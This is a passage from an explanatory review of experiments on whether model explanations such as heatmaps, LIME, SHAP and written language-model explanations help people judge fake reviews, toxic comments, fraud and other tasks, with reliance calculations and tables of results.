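No group came close to the model's own 87%, which anyone who saw the predictions could have matched by copying them.

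### More following or better judgement?

An explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow the model more often or by helping them see when to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that measuring reliance alone cannot distinguish these effects, because people who accept everything from an accurate model will also score well.

The published figures allow a rough separation, although Lai and Tan did not make this calculation themselves. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy and $r$ the reliance. There are only two possible answers, so a person is right after following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. If people followed the model equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would be

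$$A_0 = rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

For the prediction with the heatmap, this gives 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%. The observed accuracy was 72.5%, so better judgement contributed only about 1.3 percentage points.

| Help given | Expected from following alone | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 60.7% | 61.9% | 1.2 points |
| Prediction + random heatmap | 67.3% | 69.3% | 2.0 points |
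| Prediction + examples | 68.4% | 69.7% | 1.3 points |
| Prediction + heatmap | 71.2% | 72.5% | 1.3 points |
| Prediction + stated accuracy | 71.9% | 74.6% | 2.7 points |

Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points. The accuracy expected from simply following the prediction rose by almost exactly the same amount, while the contribution of people's own judgement rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

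That contribution depends on how much more often people follow right predictions than wrong ones. If $r_c$ is the reliance when the model is right and $r_w$ the reliance when it is wrong, then

$$A - A_0 = 2q(1-q)(r_c - r_w)$$

With $q$ = 0.87, the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.23. The heatmap group followed 79.4% of the right predictions and 74.1% of the wrong ones, a gap of 5.3 points, which yields 1.2 points of accuracy. (The difference from 1.3 is due to rounding.)

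Participants could have judged the model's predictions much better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same level of reliance can produce a wide range of decision accuracy. At 78.7% reliance and 87% model accuracy, decision accuracy can range from 65.7%, if people accept every wrong prediction, to 91.7%, if they reject them all. Participants in the heatmap group rejected about 21% of the predictions, and only about 16% of these rejections were correct. Random rejections would have been correct 13% of the time.

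Lai and Tan read the results more favourably. In all five conditions, people relied on the model more when it was right than when it was wrong, and Lai and Tan conclude that people can tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent. But the difference was significant only with the stated accuracy and with the random heatmap, not with the real one. The model was wrong on about 42 of the 320 reviews, so each figure for wrong predictions comes from only about 210 answers, and the study could have missed a modest effect of the real heatmap on judgement.

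Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, also interpret Lai and Tan's results to mean that participants followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They argue that this helped only because the model was much more accurate than the participants. In their own experiment, people were right 63% of the time and the model 75%, and explanations of individual predictions did not help.

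The formula for $A_0$ supports their argument. Each extra point of reliance adds $2q-1$ points of accuracy, which is 0.74 for a model that is right 87% of the time, 0.20 for one that is right 60% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time. If the model is right less than half the time, more reliance lowers accuracy.

Still, following the model more often was sensible in this task. Someone who does no better than chance will usually be wrong to overrule a model that is right 87% of the time. Participants in the heatmap group were wrong in 27.5% of cases. About 18 points of this came from rejecting correct predictions and just under 10 from accepting wrong ones. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model can therefore improve their decisions, provided the model is more accurate than they are. But the same explanation might be just as persuasive when the model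 is poor.

Explanations sometimes improve judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that heatmaps helped people no more than the prediction alone on visual puzzles. On law-school admission questions, however, explanations written by a language model helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones.

### What the reliance figures leave out

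Lai and Tan's measure counts every agreement with the model, including cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which the person and the model initially disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the model's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own earlier answer.

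In the hotel review task, people who ignored the predictions would still agree with about 51% of them, if their accuracy stayed at the control group's 51.1% and their errors were unrelated to the model's. If we also assume that nobody abandoned an answer the model shared, the observed reliance implies that people switched to the model's answer in about 28% of disagreements when they saw the prediction alone, 46% with the random heatmap and 57% with the real one. These rough estimates suggest that the real heatmap roughly doubled the model's influence, a larger effect than the rise in reliance from 64.4% to 78.7% would indicate.

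Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it. Both are calculated by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the participant's initial answer and the model's, picking the better one as often as the available information allows. The comparison is made first with no limit on how often the ideal decision-maker follows the model, then with its reliance fixed at the participants' level. Lai and Tan did not collect participants' answers before showing them the prediction, so their figures permit only the simpler calculation.

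### Random heatmaps and false accuracy figures

The random heatmap controlled for the mere presence of an explanation. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it raised reliance by 9.0 points, while the real heatmap raised it by 14.3. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points with the random heatmap and 10.6 with the real one, so about two-thirds of the benefit required no information about the model.

Lai and Tan see the remaining 5.3-point difference in reliance (p < 0.001) as evidence that people can get useful information from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. The comparison with the random heatmap does show that people responded to which words were highlighted, but not that the real highlights helped them catch errors. Compared with the random heatmap, the real one raised reliance by 4.9 points when the model was right and by 8.2 points when it was wrong. The second figure is imprecise, but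 useful information about the model's mistakes should have lowered reliance in those cases. The real highlights may have been more convincing simply because they looked more reasonable.

People can also keep trusting a model when its explanations of images are faulty. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared good highlights with misleading and random ones in an age-guessing task. Participants rated the good highlights 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71, but the faulty highlights did not significantly reduce their trust in the model's predictions.

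In a further test, Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was less accurate than it really was, but did not change its predictions.

| Claim about the model | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 87% accurate (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| 70% accurate | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 60% accurate | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 50% accurate | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60% accurate, with the odds also given as a frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
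| 50% accurate, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 65.1% |

When there are two possible answers, a model that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Participants who were told the model was 50% accurate had no reason to follow its predictions, but they followed them ten percentage points more often than participants who read no accuracy claim. Their own accuracy also rose, but only because the model was more accurate than claimed. Adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect, and reliance then did not differ significantly from reliance with the prediction alone. This suggests that many participants had taken the mention of an accuracy figure as a recommendation.

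Language models can write explanations that are much more persuasive than highlights of important words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from a model that was right half the time. They accepted many wrong answers when the explanation argued only for the answer. False trust was lowest when the explanation also gave arguments against the answer. The study had only 25 people per condition, but it suggests that giving users reasons to doubt a prediction could reduce false trust. Highlights don't provide such reasons.

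### Performance and human agency

Lai and Tan place their conditions on a spectrum from full human agency, where people decide without help, to full automation. On ethical and legal grounds, they reject fully automating the detection of deception. A government, for instance, should not be able to block information automatically because a model has labelled it false. They also cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score must not determine the severity of a sentence.

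Lai and Tan see a trade-off in the experiment. People's accuracy improved little unless they saw the model's prediction, and it was highest when they were also told that the model was 87% accurate. But each step gave the model more influence over the decision. They suggest that explanations can reduce this trade-off, since people who saw the prediction with the heatmap were nearly as accurate as those who saw it with the model's stated accuracy, and the heatmap didn't endorse the model as strongly.

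That conclusion depends on what agency means. Lai and Tan ordered the conditions by how strongly the display pushed people towards the prediction, and did not measure whether participants felt or exercised more control. People followed the model 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 79.6% with the stated accuracy, so they departed from it almost equally often. People can also reason with the true accuracy figure, and it produced the largest difference between how often they followed right and wrong predictions. These results give little reason to think that the heatmap left people with more agency. Lai and Tan warn that irrelevant details can increase trust, and call for caution in using such displays to support decisions.

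### People advised by lie-detection models

More recent experiments confirm that people often fail to benefit from an accurate lie detector, though these experiments test predictions without explanations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to each judge ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. An invented AI system rated every account on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. About half the participants read that the system was 54% accurate and the rest that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts matched those figures.

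Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true account receives a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone, but people who had its advice scored 0.76. People advised by the inaccurate system scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the system's own 0.54. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, a news report by Setionago (2026), gives the 0.76 as a detection rate of 76%, but an AUC is not a percentage of correct verdicts.

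Participants especially resisted accusations of lying. They moved the system's score an average of 19.4 points towards truthful on a 100-point scale when it classified an account as a lie, but only 5.3 points the other way when it classified one as true. They also departed further from confident accusations than from hesitant ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. The scale could explain part of the pattern, because a score near one end has room to move in only one direction. But it cannot explain all of it, because the adjustments did not grow in the same way for confident verdicts of truth.

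As with the hotel reviews, people made limited use of the stated accuracy. Accusations shifted by 17.0 points with the accurate system and 21.8 with the inaccurate one, a small difference given that the first was nearly always right and the second was barely better than chance. The participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, and Loconte and colleagues had already excluded those who could not recall the accuracy figure.

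Human review can also remove a model's advantage. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which a model alone was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule or adjust its judgements, accuracy fell to chance.

The hotel reviews are a favourable case for following the model. Text-based lie detectors range from about 60% to 90% accuracy, according to Loconte and colleagues, and transfer poorly between subjects. Language models also have their own biases. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 1.5 Flash was too inclined to believe people's opinions about their friends and to see lies in videos of interrogations about cheating. If a model were 69% accurate, following it indiscriminately in one more percentage point of cases would add only 0.38 percentage points of accuracy, about half as much as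 for the hotel reviews.

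## Does the kind of explanation matter in other decision-support experiments?

Researchers have compared kinds of explanation on product reviews, toxic comments, quiz questions, fact checking and payment fraud. Changing the method that picks the highlighted words has rarely changed how accurately people decide. Effects are more common when an explanation provides information that highlighted words don't, such as a source passage or an argument against the model's answer.

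*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier results, including Lai and Tan's. In every one, the model alone outperformed people who had its help. Several later experiments tested people's judgement more directly by using models no more accurate than the participants.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues selected 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the language model RoBERTa judged sentiment with 84% accuracy, about as well as people working alone. They also used 20 law-school admission questions, on which a second RoBERTa model scored 65% and people 67%. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed the task in each condition. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the model.

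Every assisted group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation:

- **One-sided:** LIME highlights of the words that supported the predicted sentiment.
- **Two-sided:** LIME highlights for both sentiments, in two colours.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided highlights when the model was confident and two-sided highlights when it was not.
- **Adaptive, chosen by a person:** the same rule, with phrases that one of the researchers had selected.

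For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote short arguments for the answers, because no automatic method available at the time produced reasonable ones.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when one-sided highlights were added. In none of the three tasks did any explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the prediction and confidence alone. One-sided and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly, and phrases chosen by a person were no better than LIME's. Given the variation between participants, the beer experiment would usually have detected a difference of just over two percentage points between two groups.

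Although the averages were similar, the explanations changed which mistakes people made. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Two-sided explanations weakened this effect. On the book reviews, however, one-sided highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could spot most of the model's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and so learned to rely on it less.

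The confidence score may have left little for an explanation to add. The model was wrong on only one of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about, but on seven of the other 25. Someone who followed the model on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy that people managed unaided, would score (24 + 0.82 × 25)/50, or 89%. The group that saw only the prediction and its confidence scored the same. This estimate is too high if the uncertain reviews were also harder for people.

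### Toxic comments

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) used a model that was less accurate than the participants, so following it more often could not improve their accuracy. They first collected 54 ratings from crowd workers for each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 workers then each estimated, for 48 comments, which of four bands contained the share of raters who had called the comment toxic. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the model was right 37.5% of the time.

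One neural network selected the words to highlight, and a second network classified the comment from those words alone. This selection is a form of attention built into the model, so the highlights are not post-hoc explanations. Carton and colleagues compared these full highlights with two other versions. The partial version kept only the most informative passage, and the keyword version marked words that a simple linear classifier associated with toxicity.

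| Help given | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction + full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 10.0 |
| Prediction + partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Prediction + keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 9.9 |

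Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by ten percentage points. Adding highlights of any type did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. Highlights without a prediction made people miss more toxic comments, probably because they paid less attention to the unmarked text. Full highlights shown with a prediction saved about two seconds per comment. The keywords worked about as well as the neural network's selection, although they came from a different classifier and did not always match the prediction shown with them.

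The comparison of the three versions is weaker than the group size of 80 suggests, because the model predicted that about half the comments were not toxic, and those had few or no highlights in any version. The second network's predictions depended only on the highlighted words, so the full highlights showed exactly which text it had used, but they still did not help people notice its mistakes.

### Quiz questions and reading passages

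Highlights show where a model found its evidence, while a retrieved passage can give the user new evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared the two in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues to each answer get easier and players interrupt as soon as they think they know it. Their system searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the clues so far. It could display its ten best guesses with scores, passages from the matching documents, highlights of the matching words in the question, or any combination of these.

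Thirty Quizbowl enthusiasts answered 1,983 questions and 30 crowd workers answered 600. The most helpful single display was question highlights for the enthusiasts and passages for the crowd workers. Seeing highlights and passages together gave the enthusiasts a further benefit, but not the crowd workers. The crowd workers' ranking is tentative because they gave only about 75 answers under each of the eight combinations of displays.

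One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three enthusiasts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal named *Civil Disobedience* before half of the question had appeared. Without the passage, no enthusiast answered correctly until 72% of it had appeared. The passage helped because it contained the fact they needed, so the benefit came only partly from explaining the model.

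In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) also tested passages, asking people to accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. Explanations drawn from the passages could outperform a well-calibrated confidence score, both on screen and when read aloud. But the best type of explanation differed between the two, so on-screen results are a poor basis for choosing what a voice assistant should say.

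Passages give less of an advantage if the user already has the whole text. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge answers to questions about a short text they could read in full. Each person judged eight answers, and half of those answers were wrong. Everyone believed that an AI system had produced the answers and explanations, although people had written some of them. One set of groups saw different highlights of the text:

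| Highlights shown | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 73% |
| Words that people had marked | 72% |
| The answer only | 72% |

These differences were not significant. With about 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of around 16 percentage points or more, so it cannot rank the methods. Participants did rate words marked by people as much more helpful than those either method selected, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the case of integrated gradients. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38). Across all conditions, people judged 95% of the correct answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones.

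### Matching documents

Highlights can also help when they compare documents instead of explaining a model. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a study that simplified a task conference organisers face, matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Participants read a summary and chose the matching article from a list a model had narrowed down. Those who saw highlights from standard methods, including SHAP, made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, though most believed the highlights had helped.

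In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that phrase. The researchers designed highlights for the task that marked similar sentences and phrases in the two documents. People who saw these highlights made better decisions than people who saw only the scores or who saw standard explanations. The task-specific highlights were not meant to show what the model had used, so a better decision aid is not necessarily a more faithful explanation.

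### Fraud analysts using LIME and SHAP

The closest comparison of LIME and SHAP with professional users used tabular data rather than text. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three fraud analysts who review online payments that a model finds hard to classify. The analysts saw only the transaction at first, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which traces how each step in a set of decision trees changes the score. It listed the six most influential features, such as the time since the last transaction, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

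The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Accuracy partly recovered when they also saw explanations, though not significantly, and it did not differ significantly between LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The methods often chose different features. LIME agreed with SHAP on 41% of features and with TreeInterpreter on 23.5%. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and analysts were less likely to agree that it had helped them decide faster.

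Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to their normal work. The sample kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half the transactions in the first experiment were fraudulent, and analysts could escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The new experiment also used 500 transactions per condition instead of 200 or 300, and added two conditions that showed random or irrelevant features as explanations.

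The new experiment also measured the cost of mistakes. If $v_i$ is the value of transaction $i$, the share of revenue lost, with the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after consulting the analysts, is

$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, blocked}}0.8\,v_i+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}3\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}4\,v_i}$$

Approving a fraudulent payment thus costs three times its value, and blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. The 4 in the denominator represents the sale itself plus later purchases expected to total three times its value. PDR stands for percent dollar regret.

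| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Model score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score + LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score + SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score + TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
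| Score + random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score + irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy significantly. The explanations slowed the analysts down and had no significant effect on accuracy or lost revenue. Accuracy and losses were similar when analysts saw random or irrelevant features instead of the real explanations. A later simulation, with trained models in place of the analysts, also found no benefit from the explanations.

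The choice of measure could have reversed the ranking. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also the largest loss of revenue, because analysts caught 39% of the frauds with LIME and 49% with the score alone. Neither difference from the score alone was significant, but they show how accuracy can mislead when fraud is rare. Approving every transaction would be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table. If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, it would also lose about 13% of revenue, more than any condition lost.

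The analysts' opinions also changed. They had liked LIME least in 2021, but in 2022 they were sure of their decisions more often with LIME (36% of the time) than with SHAP (27%) or the score alone (24%).

Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the differences between methods. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the slowest to use, and they saw the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed many parts of the design at once, so it is impossible to say which change made the apparent benefit disappear. The earlier evidence for that benefit was also weak. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as a statistically significant increase in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

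Rules have done no better than feature lists. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers tables of personal details and asked them to predict people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some participants saw the model's prediction with an anchor, a short rule that determines the prediction whatever the other details are. Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate about incomes, but adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). Neither helped them predict reoffending.

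### Written explanations from language models

A written explanation can state a reason, whereas a highlight leaves the reader to work one out. For *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked more than 450 crowd workers to judge whether social media posts were toxic. The four conditions were no explanation, the name of the targeted group, a description of the implied stereotype written by GPT-3.5, and a description written by experts. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, the model's descriptions improved performance by 2.4% and the experts' by 7.2%. *BiasX* contrasts these gains with the weak results for highlights, but the experiment did not compare written descriptions with highlights on the same posts, so the difference could also come from the task.

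Better-written explanations are a risk when the answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to check factual claims with explanations from a language model or passages from a search engine. People worked more efficiently with the explanations, but trusted them too much when they were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did not do significantly better than with the search results.

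Pafla and colleagues also found no clear benefit from written explanations. Participants judged 68% of answers correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 77% with human-written explanations and 73% with no explanation, but these differences were not significant. The researchers told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Such explanations justify the answer but cannot reveal how the original model reached it.

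These experiments used models that are now several generations old. The 2026 law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues did find a benefit from a language model's explanations. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no gain from human-written arguments on similar questions, but their comparison group also saw the model's confidence.

### Would experts with more at stake benefit more?

Most of these participants were crowd workers earning a few dollars. They had little to lose by being wrong and may have skimmed explanations that a professional would study, so the experiments could understate how much explanations help. Feng and Boyd-Graber's results give this some support. With the system's help, crowd workers answered about as early as the enthusiasts but less accurately, because they trusted bad suggestions that the enthusiasts ignored. People who know the subject may be better at using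 an explanation to catch a mistake.

Professionals have not always benefited from explanations. The fraud analysts knew the task and the reviewing system, but explanations did not improve their decisions. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners an AI system's advice on chest X-rays, with highlighted areas of the image, a written explanation or both. The practitioners relied too much on the advice when it came with only a written explanation, and adding the highlights reduced this overreliance.

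An often-cited study of doctors did not isolate the effect of explanations. Scott Lundberg and colleagues found that five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better when they had a model's risk estimate and a SHAP explanation. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the study had no condition with the estimate alone, so the estimate could account for the whole improvement.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also argue that simplified experiments may overstate the value of explanations, because real data are messier and real users already know much of the information in an explanation. The objection about stakes is harder to answer, because even the fraud analysts reviewed past transactions, so their mistakes cost nobody any money. People personally responsible for a decision might read explanations more carefully, but they might also more readily accept one that justifies following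 the model.

### Which differences recur across experiments?

Pooled results suggest that any average benefit is small. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. It showed no significant improvement from adding explanations to a model's advice. Effects can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, far more than any of these experiments had.

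*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations made no significant difference. The finding on explanations comes largely from comparing different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and models, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment.

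The most consistent difference is between one-sided and two-sided explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, Si and colleagues' fact-checking task and the 2026 study of false trust, people were better at rejecting wrong answers when they also saw the case against those answers. This does not always raise overall accuracy, because seeing the case against an answer can also make people reject right ones.

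People's opinions also vary with the kind of explanation, but they predict performance poorly. Pafla and colleagues' participants preferred highlights that did not help them, and the fraud analysts felt more confident but did not make better decisions. Effects on speed depend on the task. Highlights sped up work on toxic comments, but explanations slowed fraud review.

No highlighting method has reliably produced more accurate decisions than another. The evidence on LIME and SHAP comes from three people working with tabular data. None of these experiments compared LIME with attention scores as explanations of the same text model.

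## Can explanations train people, and does LIME train them better than attention?

Studying a classifier's explanations makes people slightly better at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and considerably better if highlights stay on the screen. When Lai, Liu and Tan compared LIME with attention scores, people judged reviews more accurately with LIME. But the LIME highlights had two colours and the attention highlights only one, which could explain the whole difference. Participants could also see the highlights during the test, so the experiment did not measure which method better trains people to judge reviews without them.

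### How the tutorials worked

Lai, Liu and Tan wanted people to study a model's patterns before judging any reviews. One kind of tutorial was a page of six guidelines, paraphrased from earlier research on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus more on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and use more emotional words, verbs and superlatives. Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, with words such as "small" and "bathroom". Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page.

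The other kind used ten reviews from the model's training data. The participant guessed whether each review was genuine or fake. The page then revealed the correct answer and the model's prediction, with the ten most important words in green and red. Lai, Liu and Tan chose the reviews in three ways:

- **Random:** any ten reviews.
- **SP-LIME:** ten reviews that together cover as many of the model's important words as possible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed this method along with LIME.
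- **Spaced repetition:** ten reviews in which important words come back after a gap, because education research suggests that such repetition helps people remember.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the importance of word $j$ in review $i$, or zero if the word is not among that review's top ten. The word's overall importance is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. SP-LIME looks for the set $S$ of reviews that maximises

$$\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i\in S \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j,\qquad |S|\le 10$$

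so each word counts once, however many of the ten reviews contain it. For spaced repetition, the order of the reviews matters. If $k$ is a review's place in the sequence, the objective is

$$\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\max\{k:W_{kj}>0\}-\min\{k:W_{kj}>0\}\ge 3\bigr]\,I_j$$

Suppose "Chicago" is important only in the second and fourth reviews. SP-LIME counts its full importance, but spaced repetition counts none of it because the two reviews are only two places apart. If the later review moves to fifth place, spaced repetition counts the word too.

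SP-LIME can select examples using importance values from methods other than LIME. In the first two experiments, these values were the SVM's own weights, so those experiments did not test LIME explanations. The model happened to classify all the selected examples correctly, so participants saw no misclassified examples in the tutorials.

### How students used the tutorials

Before the main experiments, 16 engineering students tried the tutorials and explained their reasoning aloud. Four students used each version: the guidelines, SP-LIME examples, spaced-repetition examples, and the guidelines with spaced-repetition examples.

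All eight students who saw guidelines remembered a few and applied them. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A few worked out more general ideas on their own, such as fake reviews lacking specific details, and one made up a rule about the length of reviews. Four students said there were too many guidelines to remember and wanted to see them while judging.

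Some students thought an AI had written the fake reviews, so Lai, Liu and Tan added questions to the main experiments to check that participants understood the task.

### Experiment 1: judging reviews without help

Each of the three experiments had 480 participants from Mechanical Turk, 80 per condition. Lai, Liu and Tan preregistered their hypotheses. Participants judged 20 reviews that the model had not trained on. In Experiment 1 they had no help. The figures below come from the charts in Lai's thesis.

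| Tutorial | Accuracy | Participants who found it useful | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 10.0 |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 |
| Guidelines + spaced-repetition examples | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 |

Only the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007) were significantly better than no tutorial. No two tutorials differed significantly in accuracy, although Lai, Liu and Tan had expected examples to beat guidelines, selected examples to beat random ones, and the combination to do best. With 80 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about five points, so the tutorials may not be equally good.

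The gains were small. Even the random examples closed only about a fifth of the gap between untrained participants and the SVM, which was right 86.3% of the time. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned, since they rated the random examples least useful but were most accurate after training on them.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations. People who studied examples practised on ten reviews and saw the correct answers, while the comparison group did neither. Practice with feedback might have helped them just as much without any highlights. The guidelines group had no practice reviews, so practice cannot explain its gain, but written guidelines are not feature attributions.

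*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) gives a definition that avoids this problem. It compares people who briefly study examples of a task with people who study a machine's explanations of the same examples. Both groups then work on new cases without further help. If $\tau_h$ is the average score after examples alone and $\tau_{ex}$ the average after explanations, the effect of the explanations is

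$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}-\tau_h$$

Measuring this effect would have required a group in Experiment 1 that saw the ten reviews and their correct answers, but no highlights or predictions.

### Experiment 2: adding help after the tutorial

In Experiment 2, all participants took the tutorial with guidelines and spaced-repetition examples, then judged the new reviews with different amounts of help. Reliance figures are available only for the groups that saw the model's predictions.

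| Help while judging | Accuracy | Reliance | Reliance when the model was right | Reliance when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – | – |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | – | – | – |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | – | – | – |
| Signed highlights + prediction | 72.3% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same + guidelines | 70.5% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same + guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% | 78.9% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

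Signed highlights raised accuracy by about ten points over no help, while unsigned highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Both displays marked the words with the largest SVM weights and differed only in whether they showed signs. Once people had signed highlights, the prediction, the guidelines and the stated accuracy brought no significant further gain.

Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, 26 did better than the model on their own 20 reviews, compared with two of 480 in Experiment 1. Lai, Liu and Tan see this as a hopeful sign that people and models together could outperform models alone. But 20 reviews is a short test, so some of the 26 may have been lucky.

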